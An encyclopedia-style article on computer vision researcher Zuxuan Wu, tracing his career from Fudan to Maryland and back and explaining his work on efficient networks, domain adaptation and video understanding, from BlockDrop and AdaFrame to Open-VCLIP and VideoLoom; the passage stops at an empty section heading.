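# Zuxuan Wu: Education, Career and Computer Vision Research

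## Education, fellowships and posts at Fudan

Zuxuan Wu is a computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai who works on computer vision, the field that builds programs to extract information from images and video. He earned a master's degree at Fudan and a doctorate at the University of Maryland in 2020, then returned to Fudan as a faculty member. On his homepage, Wu lists his current interests as large-scale video understanding, video generation and efficient architectures (network designs that need less computing power).

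### How computer vision models work

An image reaches a computer as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel, for red, green and blue. A vision program turns that grid into useful information, such as the name of an object or the action in a video clip. In the introduction to his dissertation, *Image and Video Understanding with Constrained Resources* (2020), Wu mentions shopping sites that sort product photographs and self-driving cars that must recognise pedestrians as they appear.

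The main tool when Wu was a student was the convolutional network, a neural network that applies the same small filters across an image, layer after layer. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps whose settings, called weights, come from training. For a black-and-white picture, a filter three pixels wide and three high has nine weights. At each position, the network multiplies the nine pixel values under the filter by these weights and adds up the results. If the left column of weights is negative and the right column positive, the sum is large wherever the picture goes from dark to light, so the filter detects vertical edges. The next layer applies its own filters to the output of the first, so edges can combine into corners, and corners into wheels or faces.

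Each number in the first layer depends on a square of the picture three pixels wide. In the second layer the square is five pixels wide, and after ten such layers it is still only 21 pixels wide. Real networks also shrink the image between layers, which makes the square grow faster, but it usually takes many layers before distant parts of a picture can affect one another. Depth also improves accuracy, and Wu writes of networks with hundreds of layers, but deeper networks need more computation. Li, Wu and colleagues (2020) report in *2D or not 2D?* that ResNet50, a standard convolutional network, uses 4.1 billion arithmetic operations to label a single image.

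A transformer gets around the distance problem. It is a neural network that relates all parts of its input to one another through learned weights called attention. For images, the model typically cuts the picture into patches and computes three lists of numbers from each patch: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query of each patch with the keys of all patches, which gives a score for every pair, and rescales each patch's scores so that they add up to one. The new description of a patch is then the average of all the values, weighted by those scores. In symbols:

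Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the patches, d is the length of one query, and softmax is the rescaling step. A patch in one corner can use information from a patch in the opposite corner within a single layer. But the number of pairs grows quickly. A picture cut into 14 rows of 14 patches has 196 patches and needs 38,416 scores.

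In *M2TR*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021) used transformers to detect forged faces because, they argue, convolutions are good at local detail but miss how pixels relate across the whole image.

Both kinds of network usually learn from labelled data. People label each example with the right answer, say "goldfish" or "castle", and the network produces a probability for every possible answer. A formula called the loss then measures the error, commonly as the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right answer. For a picture of a goldfish, the loss is about 0.11 if the network gave "goldfish" a probability of 90%, and about 2.30 if it gave 10%. The training program changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times.

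People have to supply those labels, which is very expensive for some tasks. In semantic segmentation, where the program assigns a class to each pixel, annotators have to mark up entire images, and Wu points out that a reliable model needs examples with different lighting, seasons and camera positions. His doctorate focused on two problems, the expense of labeling and the amount of computation required.

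### From Fudan to Maryland

Wu's earliest degree on record is a master's from Fudan, where he studied under Yu-Gang Jiang and Xiangyang Xue. The University of Maryland's *PhD student Zuxuan Wu named inaugural Snap Fellow*, an undated notice, mentions the degree but not its year. At the time of the notice, Wu was a first-year doctoral student with seven published papers and had interned with Leonid Sigal at Disney Research. Jiang, who works on multimedia and computer vision, has been a professor in Fudan's School of Computer Science since 2011, according to Fudan University's *姜育刚 JIANG, Yugang*, and he remained important to Wu's career long after the master's.

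He probably started at Maryland in autumn 2016, because *Zuxuan Wu, Doctoral Student in CfAR, Is Named Microsoft Research Ph.D. Fellow* (2019), a January 2019 announcement by the university's institute for advanced computer studies (UMIACS), says he was in his third year. Wu did his doctoral work at the Center for Automation Research (CfAR). His adviser was Larry Davis, then the center's director and a Distinguished University Professor of computer science.

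Two companies supported Wu as a student. The first was Snap, the maker of Snapchat, which chose him for its first class of research fellows. Snap selected fellows based on the quality of their research, its relevance to the company, their performance in technical courses and their ability to communicate.

Sources differ on the number of fellows and the year of this award. According to Maryland's notice, Wu joined eleven other doctoral students, making twelve fellows, but Wu's biography in Chen, Wang and colleagues' *Multi-Prompt Progressive Alignment for Multi-Source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (July 2025) gives the number as "10 people Worldwide". Twelve is almost certainly right, because Snap Research's list of past fellows has twelve names for Wu's year, all at American universities and four of them at Carnegie Mellon. Snap lists the group under 2018, while the biography dates the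 fellowship to 2017. These appear to be the same award, since Maryland's notice describes the class as Snap's first and Snap lists no earlier one. The 2017 date also better fits a first-year student who began in autumn 2016.

The Microsoft Research PhD Fellowship came next and is more firmly dated, since UMIACS announced it on 18 January 2019. The two-year fellowship covered tuition and included a stipend for living expenses and conference travel. UMIACS and the biography agree that ten doctoral students received it that year. The biography's "Worldwide" is too broad, however, because according to UMIACS the fellowship was for students at North American universities. UMIACS also credited Wu with systems that did well in international competitions, including the YouTube-8M Video Classification Challenge.

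By the autumn of 2019 Wu was affiliated with Facebook AI as well as Maryland, according to *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (Wu, Lim and colleagues, 2019), a paper on fooling object detectors. The affiliation line does not specify whether he was an intern at Facebook AI or had some other role. His co-author Ser-Nam Lim was at Facebook AI, and Tom Goldstein, also a co-author, had the same two affiliations as Wu.

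Goldstein also sat on Wu's doctoral committee. Davis chaired it, and the other members were Rama Chellappa, David Jacobs and Abhinav Shrivastava. Wu's 2020 dissertation is about recognising images and video with limited computation and few labels. In the acknowledgements, Wu thanks five mentors "in academia and industry": Jiang, Sigal, Rogerio Feris, Caiming Xiong and Lim. Wu's ties to Sigal go back to Disney Research, and those to Lim go back to Facebook. The thanks to Jiang show that Wu had kept up his connection with Fudan while in the United States.

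### The return to Fudan

The exact date Wu joined the Fudan faculty is less certain. Neither his homepage nor the 2025 biography gives it, and the title page of his dissertation has a year but no month. The best evidence is the affiliations on his papers.

*2D or not 2D?*, by Li and colleagues, first appeared in December 2020. The April 2021 version lists Wu as corresponding author, with a Fudan address and email, while his co-authors, including Davis, are all at Maryland. *GTA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which also first appeared in December 2020, lists him at Fudan too. Authors sometimes correct their affiliations when they revise a paper, so the December dates alone do not prove that he was there by then. Wu was at Fudan by April 2021 at the latest, and most likely by the end of 2020.

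These dates leave little time for another job between his doctorate and Fudan. If he was at Fudan in December 2020, the gap was less than a year. At most, it was sixteen months, from January 2020 to April 2021. His homepage and biography list no postdoctoral position or company post in that time. It is also unclear from either source whether he started as an associate professor or was promoted later.

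Wu kept working with his Maryland office mates after the move. Hengduo Li and Xitong Yang co-wrote the two papers from December 2020 with him. A third, Xintong Han, who had moved to the company Huya, worked with him on the forged-face detector. In the detector paper, Wang and colleagues list Wu under Fudan's School of Computer Science and two Shanghai research centres attached to the same group, the Shanghai Key Lab of Intelligent Information Processing and the Shanghai Collaborative Innovation Center on Intelligent Visual Computing.

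Jiang was dean of the School of Computer Science from 2018 to 2021, so Wu probably returned to a school run by his former supervisor. Wu also belongs to the Fudan Vision and Learning Laboratory, which Jiang founded. Its fields include large-scale video recognition, video captioning and trustworthy machine learning. The laboratory says its techniques have been used outside the university, for example to detect defects in high-speed railway infrastructure. Jiang and Wu have since published together regularly, and they jointly supervise at least one doctoral student, Haoran Chen.

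### Present post and the 2025 reorganisation

Wu's homepage and his 2025 biography both list him as an associate professor at Fudan, but in different parts of the university. A December 2025 copy of the homepage lists him in the School of Computer Science. The July 2025 paper by Chen and colleagues lists him at the Institute of Trustworthy Embodied AI, along with Jiang and the paper's three student authors.

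Fudan changed its computing departments between the old description and the new one. It unveiled its embodied AI institute on 31 March 2025, according to China Daily's *Fudan University unveils embodied AI institute* (2025). Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that acts in the physical world through a body, usually a robot's. Fudan wants the institute to pursue both basic theory and practical uses. The institute brings together researchers in computer vision, natural language processing, robotics, control systems and the ethics of technology, according to Jin (2025), in *Shanghai's Fudan University Sets Up New Embodied AI Institute*. It suits a specialist in video, since a robot has to interpret a continuous stream of images before it can act on them.

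At almost the same time, a new college replaced the School of Computer Science. Yijian Wu, a software engineering researcher at Fudan, was in the school from July 2006 to March 2025 and has been in the new college since April 2025, according to his staff page. The college's Chinese name translates roughly as the college of computing and intelligence innovation. In English it appears to be called the College of Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence, a name used on the page of Siyu Zhu, a Fudan professor of computer vision, and on Fudan University's *Lab of Machine Vision* page. Jiang, a vice president of the university since December 2023, also became dean of its College of Intelligent Robotics and Advanced Manufacturing in 2025.

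Zuxuan Wu's homepage is probably out of date. Its list of conference duties stops at 2024, and the new college seems to have replaced the school it names about eight months before the December 2025 copy. Such lags are fairly common. Yijian Wu's introduction still places him in the School of Computer Science, although the work history on the same page shows that he left it. The July 2025 biography is therefore a better source for Zuxuan Wu's position, and it lists him as an associate professor at the Institute of Trustworthy Embodied AI. He may also hold a post in the new college, since a university institute and a teaching college can share staff, but neither his homepage nor his biography mentions one.

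### Conference service, honours and citations

Wu was an area chair in 2023 and 2024 for the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, which covers machine learning in general, and the IEEE Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition. These are two of the most important annual conferences where computer vision researchers publish. An area chair oversees the reviews for a batch of submissions and recommends which ones to accept. Wu also lists service on the senior programme committees of two general AI conferences, the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2023 and 2024 and the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2023. These roles are for established researchers, and he was doing them within about three years of his doctorate.

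His biography records one honour from his time at Fudan, an honourable mention among the AI 2000 Most Influential Scholars in 2021.

As of August 2025, the Rankless profile *Zuxuan Wu*, which draws on the open publication database OpenAlex, listed 71 papers and about 2,300 citations. It classed 64 papers under computer vision and 37 under artificial intelligence, with many counted in both. The most frequent topics were models that combine several kinds of data, such as images and text (32 papers), and recognition of human poses and actions (28).

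The citation total is somewhat low because Rankless counts only citations from papers that have themselves been cited. Google Scholar normally gives higher numbers because it also includes preprints and theses. Papers Wu led count the same as those where he was one of many co-authors, so the paper count is a poor measure of his own contribution.

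## Doctoral research on using less computation and fewer labels

Wu's dissertation addresses shortages of computing power and human annotation together because they have the same cause. The most accurate vision networks of the time were very deep and learned from millions of hand-labelled examples. Both problems arise in self-driving cars, which need immediate results from models trained on street scenes labelled pixel by pixel. The two halves of the dissertation otherwise have little in common, with three chapters on reducing computation, two on reducing labelling, and no method that does both.

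The three computing chapters use conditional computation, which varies how much of a network runs depending on the input. Most earlier methods shrank a network once and then ran the smaller version on every image. Wu points out that people recognise most objects at a glance and look longer only when a scene is cluttered or something is partly hidden. By the same logic, a program should use less computation on easy images than on hard ones.

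### Skipping layers with BlockDrop

Wu started with the residual network, or ResNet, a convolutional network built from blocks that a program can skip. Each block computes a correction and adds it to its own input:

yᵢ₊₁ = Fᵢ(yᵢ) + yᵢ

Here yᵢ is the input to block i and Fᵢ is the block's computation. If the program skips the block, the input passes through unchanged and the next block can still use it. Other researchers had found that removing one block from a trained ResNet does little harm, but removing more increases errors. In *BlockDrop* (2017), Wu, Nagarajan and colleagues attributed those errors to removing the same blocks for every image.

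BlockDrop selects blocks with a second, much smaller ResNet called the policy network, because 54 blocks allow about 18 quadrillion on-off settings, too many to try. Before the main network starts, the policy network processes the image in one pass and gives each block a probability of staying on. The program uses these probabilities to choose which blocks to run, and runs only those to produce the answer. The policy network adds computation equal to only 3% to 5% of the full ResNet's.

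The policy network learns from a reward:

R(u) = 1 − (|u|₀ / K)² if the answer is correct

R(u) = −γ if the answer is wrong

In this formula, u is the list of choices, |u|₀ is the number of blocks kept, K is the total number of blocks, and γ is a penalty that the researchers set. For one image and a network with 54 blocks, a correct answer that uses 27 blocks earns 1 − (27/54)² = 0.75, and a correct answer that uses all 54 earns 0. A wrong answer earns −γ regardless of how many blocks it uses. Wu tried penalties of 2, 5 and 10.

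The penalty controls how much risk is worth taking. Suppose the full network is certain to get an image right, for a reward of 0. Using half the blocks then earns a higher average reward only if the shortened network is right more than 73% of the time with a penalty of 2, or more than 93% of the time with a penalty of 10. Because of the square in the formula, dropping the first of 54 blocks raises the reward for a correct answer by 0.037, while going from two blocks to one raises it by only 0.001, so there is little reason to drop nearly all the blocks.

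Training uses reinforcement learning, or learning from trial and reward. For each training image, the program samples a set of blocks, runs them and calculates the reward. It compares this with the reward for the set that the policy network currently rates most probable. The program then changes the weights to make the sampled choices more likely if their reward was higher, and less likely if it was lower.

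This did not work when Wu and his co-authors started with random choices for every block. They therefore kept most blocks on at first and let the policy network control only the last block, then the last two, and so on back through the network. Finally, they trained both networks together so that the ResNet could adjust to its missing blocks.

On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes, the full 54-block network was 93.2% accurate. BlockDrop reached 93.6% with an average of 16.9 blocks and about 65% fewer operations. The joint training was essential, since accuracy before it was only 75.4%. Choosing blocks separately for each image made less difference, because a fixed set of 17 evenly spaced blocks reached 92.7% after the same kind of extra training. The gap between the two was larger on the 100-class CIFAR-100, where BlockDrop scored 73.7% and evenly spaced blocks 69.9%.

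ImageNet is a harder test, with 1,000 categories of ordinary photographs. BlockDrop matched the 76.4% accuracy of a 33-block ResNet while using 24.8 blocks on average and 20% fewer operations. A simple alternative, a fixed ResNet with 25 blocks, again came close, scoring 75.9% with slightly less computation. BlockDrop did use more blocks on harder pictures, for example 18 for easy pictures of artichokes and 28 for hard ones.

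Wu shared first authorship of BlockDrop with Tushar Nagarajan of the University of Texas at Austin. *SkipNet* (2017), which came out the same month as BlockDrop, also chooses which ResNet layers to skip for each image, and it cut computation by 12% to 30% without losing accuracy.

### Choosing video frames with AdaFrame and LiteEval

Video allows more computation to be skipped because neighbouring frames are often almost identical. The usual method was to run a large network on many evenly spaced frames and average the predictions. *AdaFrame* (Wu, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) selects which frames to process instead of which layers to run.

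AdaFrame uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a summary forward. At each step it takes in one frame, predicts the video's label, chooses the next frame to examine, and estimates how much additional frames would help. During training, the network receives a reward for a frame only if that frame raises the margin between the right label's score and the highest wrong label's score above its previous best. If the margin goes from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.4, the reward is 0.3 for the second frame and zero for the third. At test time, AdaFrame stops once the estimated benefit of more frames has repeatedly fallen well below its earlier peak.

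AdaFrame cannot label a live stream because it needs the whole video in advance. It first builds a rough overview from 16 small frames spread across the full length. It can then choose its next frame from anywhere in the video, including earlier parts, and in one test it jumped backwards at least once in 42.8% of videos.

Wu tested AdaFrame on FCVID, which has 91,223 YouTube videos in 239 categories, and on ActivityNet, which has about 20,000 videos of 200 human activities. Wu scored it by mean average precision, which is high when a model ranks the true examples of each category above the other videos. FCVID videos last 167 seconds on average, and Wu sampled one frame per second. AdaFrame scored 80.2% on FCVID using an average of 8.21 frames per video, the same as averaging predictions over every sampled frame. On ActivityNet, it scored 71.5% with 8.65 frames, compared with 70.2% for averaging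 over all of them. However, much of the saving is possible without learning which frames to choose, since ten evenly spaced frames scored 78.9% on FCVID and 68.6% on ActivityNet.

Wu reports that AdaFrame uses 58.9% less computation on FCVID and 63.3% less on ActivityNet than processing 25 evenly spaced frames. These percentages may be based on an error, because the operation counts behind them, 80.2 and 71.5 billion, are the same numbers as the two accuracy scores, and the larger count is for FCVID, where AdaFrame used fewer frames. Processing a frame takes 7.82 billion operations and the overview takes 1.32 billion, which gives totals of about 66 billion for FCVID and 69 billion for ActivityNet. The true saving would then be about two-thirds on both datasets.

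Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *LiteEval*, removed the need to look at later frames in advance. LiteEval processes frames in the order they arrive and varies only how closely it examines each one. It runs a small network on a half-resolution copy of every frame, which takes 0.08 billion operations per frame. A gate then uses the result and information from earlier frames to determine whether to run a large ResNet on the full-size frame, which takes almost 100 times as many operations.

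Each of the two feature extractors has its own LSTM. When the gate skips the extractor that uses more computation, the program copies the summary from the other extractor's LSTM into the skipped extractor's LSTM, so an up-to-date prediction is always available. Without this copying, the FCVID score fell from 80.0% to 65.7%.

LiteEval also drops reinforcement learning. During training, it replaces the gate's yes-or-no choice with a smooth approximation called Gumbel-softmax, so the gate's weights can be trained in the same way as all the others. An extra term in the loss keeps use of the more compute-intensive network near a target, which Wu set at 5% of frames. A version trained with reinforcement learning scored only 74.2% on FCVID and needed more than twice the computation.

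LiteEval scored 80.0% on FCVID, matching the result from 25 evenly spaced frames, with 94.3 billion operations instead of 195.5 billion. On ActivityNet it scored 72.7% against 70.0%, using 95.1 billion operations. It saves about half the computation, probably less than AdaFrame does, but it works on live video.

### Learning from context and synthetic streets

To reduce labelling, Wu tried two substitutes for human annotation: the layout of objects in ordinary photographs, and computer-generated scenes with automatic labels.

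*Weakly-Supervised Spatial Context Networks* (2017) describes a network that learns from the layout of photographs by predicting the features of one patch from another patch and the distance and direction between them. A patch showing the side of a car, for example, makes another car beside it more likely. After this training, accuracy on VOC2007, a standard set of photographs with 20 kinds of object, rose from 76.9% to 79.0% for naming objects and from 58.7% to 59.4% for locating them. These gains are modest, and the method supplements training on human labels rather than replacing it, since the network had already learned from ImageNet's labels.

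Synthetic scenes could save even more labelling work, because video game software can automatically identify which pixels belong to a road or a pedestrian. But a model trained on game images does badly on real streets, where colours, textures and lighting differ. Domain adaptation corrects for this by making a model trained on one kind of data work on another kind that has few or no labels. *DCAN* (Wu, Han and colleagues, 2018) does this by matching simple statistics.

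Inside a convolutional network, each filter produces a grid of numbers called a channel. The mean and standard deviation of a channel carry much of an image's style, while the positions of high and low values carry its layout. DCAN changes the style and leaves the layout alone. For each channel of a synthetic image it calculates

F̂ = σₜ × (F − μₛ) / σₛ + μₜ

where F is a value in the channel, μₛ and σₛ are the channel's mean and standard deviation in the synthetic image, and μₜ and σₜ are the same statistics in a real one. Suppose a channel has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 in the game image, and a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1 in the real photograph. A value of 12 is one standard deviation above the first mean, so it becomes 5, one standard deviation above the second. It stays in the same place in the grid, so the game's labels still fit.

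DCAN applies this step twice. An image generator first redraws the game scene in the style of a randomly chosen real photograph. The segmentation network then matches its internal channels to the same photograph. After training, the network works directly on real images without the matching step. Many competing methods trained a second network to distinguish synthetic features from real ones, and trained the first to produce features that the second could not distinguish. Wu avoided this adversarial training because it is notoriously difficult to get working.

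The synthetic images came from Synthia, a set of rendered city scenes, and GTA5, a set of images from the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. The real ones came from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs from 50 cities. DCAN was trained on 2,975 of these without their labels, and Wu tested it on 500 others. The scores below are mean intersection over union, which is the number of pixels that both the prediction and the correct labels assign to a class, divided by the number that either assigns to it, averaged over all classes.

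| Synthetic training set | Segmentation network | No adaptation | DCAN | Trained on real labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthia | FCN8s-VGG16 | 25.9% | 35.4% | 62.0% |
| Synthia | PSPNet | 29.5% | 38.4% | 72.2% |
| GTA5 | FCN8s-VGG16 | 27.8% | 36.2% | 60.2% |
| GTA5 | PSPNet | 33.3% | 41.7% | 72.0% |

DCAN raised scores by eight to ten points in every case and beat the two earlier methods that Wu compared it with. But with PSPNet, the stronger network, it closed only about a fifth of the gap to training on real labels. Most of the gain came from redrawing the images. With Synthia and the weaker network, that step alone raised the score from 25.9% to 33.8%, and matching channels inside the segmentation network added the last 1.6 points.

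DCAN was a joint project with GE Global Research, where Ser-Nam Lim then worked, so Wu was collaborating with Lim before Lim joined Facebook.

### Do fewer operations save time?

Wu measures efficiency mainly by counting arithmetic operations because the count does not depend on the hardware. But the count leaves out the time a processor spends moving data, which is part of the total running time users care about.

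The dissertation includes one direct test of speed, on a single graphics processor. With the 54-block network, BlockDrop cut the time per CIFAR-10 image from 24.1 to 10.9 milliseconds, or about 55% (Wu and colleagues report 52.3%, which does not match the times). With a 15-block network, the time fell only from 7.71 to 6.56 milliseconds, or 15%, although BlockDrop's main result for that network was 37% fewer operations. A version that chose blocks one at a time as the image moved through the network took 29.1 milliseconds on the 54-block network, longer than running every block. BlockDrop therefore saves time only because it makes all its choices at once, and it saves less than the operation counts imply.

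The 20% saving on ImageNet is measured in operations. Wu estimates that it would save a service handling a billion images around 1,000 hours of processor time a day. This estimate seems to assume that processor time falls in proportion to the number of operations.

Later work by others shows that the time saved by skipping computation depends heavily on the hardware. In *Latency-aware Spatial-wise Dynamic Networks* (2022), a ResNet that skipped individual positions in an image did much less arithmetic than the full network but ran slower on a V100, a powerful data-centre chip, because fetching data from memory was the bottleneck. On a weaker chip, where arithmetic takes most of the time, the savings were closer to the theoretical figure. *Latency-aware Unified Dynamic Networks for Efficient Image Recognition* (2023) compares several kinds of skipping by actual running time, and skipping whole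 layers, as BlockDrop does, generally performs best.

Skipping even whole layers does not save time in every system. Software that serves language models usually processes many requests together and is designed for each one to pass through every layer. *vSkipper* (2026) reports that a language model that skipped an average of 8 of its 32 layers generated text 21.0% more slowly when handling one request at a time, and 14.6% more slowly when handling eight.

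For AdaFrame and LiteEval, Wu gives only operation counts. Their savings probably carry over to running time better than most methods' savings do, because each skipped frame avoids a complete run of a large network. But both also make their decisions one after another, which may reduce the benefit, and its size is unknown without timings.

### From AdaViT to BlockDance

At Fudan, Wu applied conditional computation to transformers. *AdaViT* (Meng, Li and colleagues, 2021) lets a vision transformer skip image patches, whole blocks, and attention heads, the parallel units within a block that each compute their own attention scores. Wu and Jiang were the corresponding authors. A small decision network before nearly every block selects what to keep and is trained with Gumbel-softmax, like LiteEval's gate.

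The full transformer scored 81.9% on ImageNet with 8.5 billion operations per image, well above the ResNet that BlockDrop had sped up four years earlier. AdaViT scored 81.1% with 3.9 billion. Random choices with the same amount of computation scored only 71.5%, even after extra training, so the learned choices mattered. But Swin-T, a transformer with a fixed design, scored 81.3% with 4.5 billion operations, so a better architecture could save almost as much computation.

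Meng and colleagues give no running times, and there are reasons to doubt that AdaViT is twice as fast. It chooses what to compute block by block, as the slow version of BlockDrop did. It also skips attention heads, which saved less time than skipping layers on every device tested in *Latency-aware Unified Dynamic Networks for Efficient Image Recognition*.

AdaViT also became part of a later Maryland dissertation, *Effective Training and Efficient Inference of Deep Neural Networks for Visual Understanding* (2022), which, like Wu's, addresses both the computation and the annotation that neural networks require.

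By 2025 Wu was working on image and video generation. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps, running the whole network each time. In *BlockDance*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) noticed that much of this computation is repetitive. After the early steps set the rough structure of a picture, the first 20 or so of the network's 28 blocks produce nearly the same output from one step to the next, while the last blocks are still adding texture and detail.

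BlockDance therefore runs the full network at one step and stores the output of block 20. The next step starts from that output and runs only the remaining blocks. The standard recipe runs the first 40% of steps in full, which is 20 steps in a 50-step job. If every second step after those reuses stored output, 15 steps run only about eight blocks each, and the total number of block runs falls by about 21%. The method works on existing models without retraining.

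BlockDance reports measured running times, unlike AdaViT. On an A100 data-centre graphics processor, the method sped up two image generators by 37.4% and 25.4% and a video generator by 34.8%, with little change in the output.

The basic method follows the same schedule for every picture, but a second version, BlockDance-Ada, uses conditional computation and closely resembles BlockDrop. A small network takes the text prompt and the half-formed picture as input, then chooses in one pass which of the remaining steps to run in full. It is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for skipping computation. Because a generated picture has no correct label, BlockDance-Ada uses a score for visual quality and fit to the prompt where BlockDrop checks whether the label is right. Wu was the corresponding author, and two of his three co-authors worked only at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

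## Video and robot learning research at Fudan

Wu and Yu-Gang Jiang have published together since 2014, when Wu was a student at Fudan. The computer science bibliography dblp lists three joint papers from that year. One is about combining different kinds of video features in a neural network. The other two are contest entries, one for labelling mobile phone videos and one for detecting violent scenes.

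Jiang's group studies how to recognise actions and events in ordinary web videos, and collects the videos needed for this research. Jiang was first author of the 2011 paper that introduced Columbia Consumer Videos (CCV), a set of 9,317 YouTube videos in 20 classes. A 2015 paper by Jiang, Wu and three others, including Shih-Fu Chang of Columbia University, introduced the larger Fudan-Columbia Video Dataset (FCVID), which contains about 4,200 hours of video. Wu later tested AdaFrame and LiteEval on FCVID.

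Wu and Jiang kept working together while Wu was at Maryland. Wu was first author of a 2017 paper presenting the Large-Scale Video Classification Challenge, written with Jiang, Chang and Larry Davis, Wu's Maryland adviser. Wu, Jiang and Davis also worked together on LiteEval and a program that predicts which clothes go well together. dblp lists joint work by Wu and Jiang for every year from 2014 to early 2026 except 2020.

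Wu's output has grown since his return, from 22 preprints in 2021 to 47 in 2025. As of 26 February 2026, dblp listed 100 conference papers, 22 journal articles and 172 preprints, though most of the published papers also appear as preprints. Wu's Rankless profile is incomplete, since it lists only 71 papers.

### Combining appearance, motion and order

The leading neural networks for video in 2014 processed single frames and very short bursts of motion. They ignored the order of events, such as how people at a birthday party often make a wish, then blow out candles, then eat cake. In *Modeling Spatial-Temporal Clues in a Hybrid Deep Learning Framework for Video Classification*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2015) added information about this order to their model.

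Their system starts with two convolutional networks. One processes single frames, which show objects and backgrounds, and the other processes optical flow, a map of how far each pixel moves between neighbouring frames. An LSTM for each network then processes that network's features in frame order and makes a prediction at the end of the video. Separately, the system averages the features from both networks over the whole video, and a fusion network combines appearance with motion. The final output is a weighted average of all the predictions.

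The fusion network has to learn which appearance and motion features belong together. Training therefore adds a penalty on its weights:

Σᵢ √(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ²)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects feature j to neuron i. If one neuron uses an appearance feature with weight 3 and a motion feature with weight 4, the penalty is √(9 + 16) = 5. If two neurons handle the features separately, the penalty is 3 + 4 = 7, so it favours neurons that use both. A second penalty, the sum of the absolute weights, is 7 in both cases. It removes weights that contribute little, so some neurons can still specialise in one kind of feature.

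The system reached 91.3% accuracy on UCF-101, a set of 13,320 short clips of 101 human actions, where the best earlier result was 89.6%. On CCV, it reached 83.5% mean average precision, compared with the previous best of 70.6% from Wu and Jiang's 2014 method.

The order of frames helped most in combination with the other information. On CCV, the LSTM for single frames scored only 43.3%, compared with 75.0% for the matching convolutional network, yet averaging the two gave 77.9%. The fusion network mattered less, since averaging the convolutional networks and LSTMs without it already gave 90.1% on UCF-101 and 81.7% on CCV.

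The system was also slow, taking nearly 16 seconds to process an eight-second clip on one graphics processor. Most of that time was spent extracting the features. Wu's doctoral work on skipping frames and layers addressed this kind of delay.

A longer version, *Modeling Multimodal Clues in a Hybrid Deep Learning Framework for Video Classification* (2017), added sound and the relationships between classes.

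### Recognising new actions with Open-VCLIP

The 2015 system could name only the classes in its training data. CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021, can also recognize classes it was not trained on. It turns an image and a piece of text into two lists of numbers and measures how similar the lists are. To classify an image, a program uses CLIP to compare it with the name of each candidate class and picks the closest match.

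CLIP processes still images, however, and further training on videos can damage its ability to recognise new classes. The usual training set, Kinetics-400, has only 400 action names, a tiny vocabulary compared with the text CLIP learned from. In *Open-VCLIP*, Weng, Yang and colleagues (2023) looked for a compromise between the original model and one trained on video.

They first changed CLIP's attention so that each image patch can draw on the frames immediately before and after its own. This adds no new weights, so every weight in the video model has a counterpart in the original CLIP. The two sets can then be mixed:

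θ = λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B

In this formula, θ_A stands for the original CLIP weights, θ_B stands for the weights after video training, and λ is the share of the original weights in the mix. If a weight is 0.20 in CLIP and 0.60 after video training, and λ is 0.25, the mixed weight is 0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.60 = 0.50.

Mixing two finished models can fail because ordinary training doesn't ensure that their mixed weights work well. At each training step, Open-VCLIP therefore also tests a random mixture of the video model and the original CLIP, with up to 60% from CLIP. It updates the video weights to reduce the errors of both the video model and the mixture. The final model also averages the video weights from different points in training, which makes it less dependent on when training stopped.

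The results below are for the largest model, without training on the test sets. HMDB-51 is another collection of human actions, and the Kinetics-600 test uses only classes absent from Kinetics-400.

| Test set | Original CLIP | Ordinary video training | Open-VCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101 | 80.5% | 85.0% | 87.9% |
| HMDB-51 | 55.0% | 51.9% | 58.3% |
| Kinetics-600, new classes | 76.2% | 74.9% | 81.1% |

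Kinetics-600 is the cleanest test because the other two datasets may share a few actions with the training data. Ordinary training slightly lowered CLIP's score on Kinetics-600, while Open-VCLIP raised it by 4.9 points.

The best mixture depends on the task. With λ at 0.5, one version labelled 78.9% of Kinetics-400 clips correctly and ranked the right video first for 31.3% of written descriptions in a search test. With λ at 0.7, its accuracy on the familiar clips fell to 73.4%, but its search score rose to 33.2%.

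In *Building an Open-Vocabulary Video CLIP Model with Better Architectures, Optimization and Data* (2023), Wu, Weng and colleagues addressed the small vocabulary by using two other models, BLIP-2 and Llama-2, to write captions for the training videos. The captions gave the model more varied text than 400 action names.

### Finding when and where with VideoLoom

Open-VCLIP gives a whole clip one label. More recent models answer questions about a video, such as when a swimmer dives or which pixels show the swimmer. *VideoLoom* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces one model that answers both kinds of question.

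Finding the right moment takes many frames, while outlining a person takes fine detail, and processing many frames in fine detail would take too much computation. VideoLoom instead processes up to 128 frames at low detail, with 16 tokens (units of language model input) each, and five frames at high detail, with 256 tokens each. For 128 frames, the total is 3,328 tokens, about a tenth of the 32,768 needed to process them all at high detail. A language model uses these tokens to find the moment, and a segmentation model called SAM2 outlines the person and follows them through the video.

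Few datasets label both time and place, so Shi and colleagues used other AI models to make one. Their software splits each video into shots, finds the main person and tracks that person's outline. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then describes what the person does and when. People checked the tracking, and the whole process produced 8,710 labelled shots.

VideoLoom did best on questions that combine time and place, such as where a person is when they throw a frisbee. On the group's own test, LoomBench, its predicted times overlapped with the correct ones by 41.6% on average, compared with 25.4% for a combination of two specialised models, one for time and one for outlines. VideoLoom had an advantage here because the same software produced its training data and the first draft of the test. In a trial with a smaller version of VideoLoom, removing that training data cut the overlap from 34.8% to 29.8%,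 so the data accounts for part of the lead but probably not all of it.

VideoLoom's results on established tests are more mixed. It scored 63.1% on ReVOS, which tests outlining objects from descriptions, compared with 60.0% for the best earlier model. On Charades-STA, which tests finding the right moment in a video, it located 48.3% of events accurately, compared with 56.9% for UniTime, a specialised model. Shi and colleagues attribute that gap to UniTime's larger training set and more complicated search.

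### Animating a person with StableAnimator

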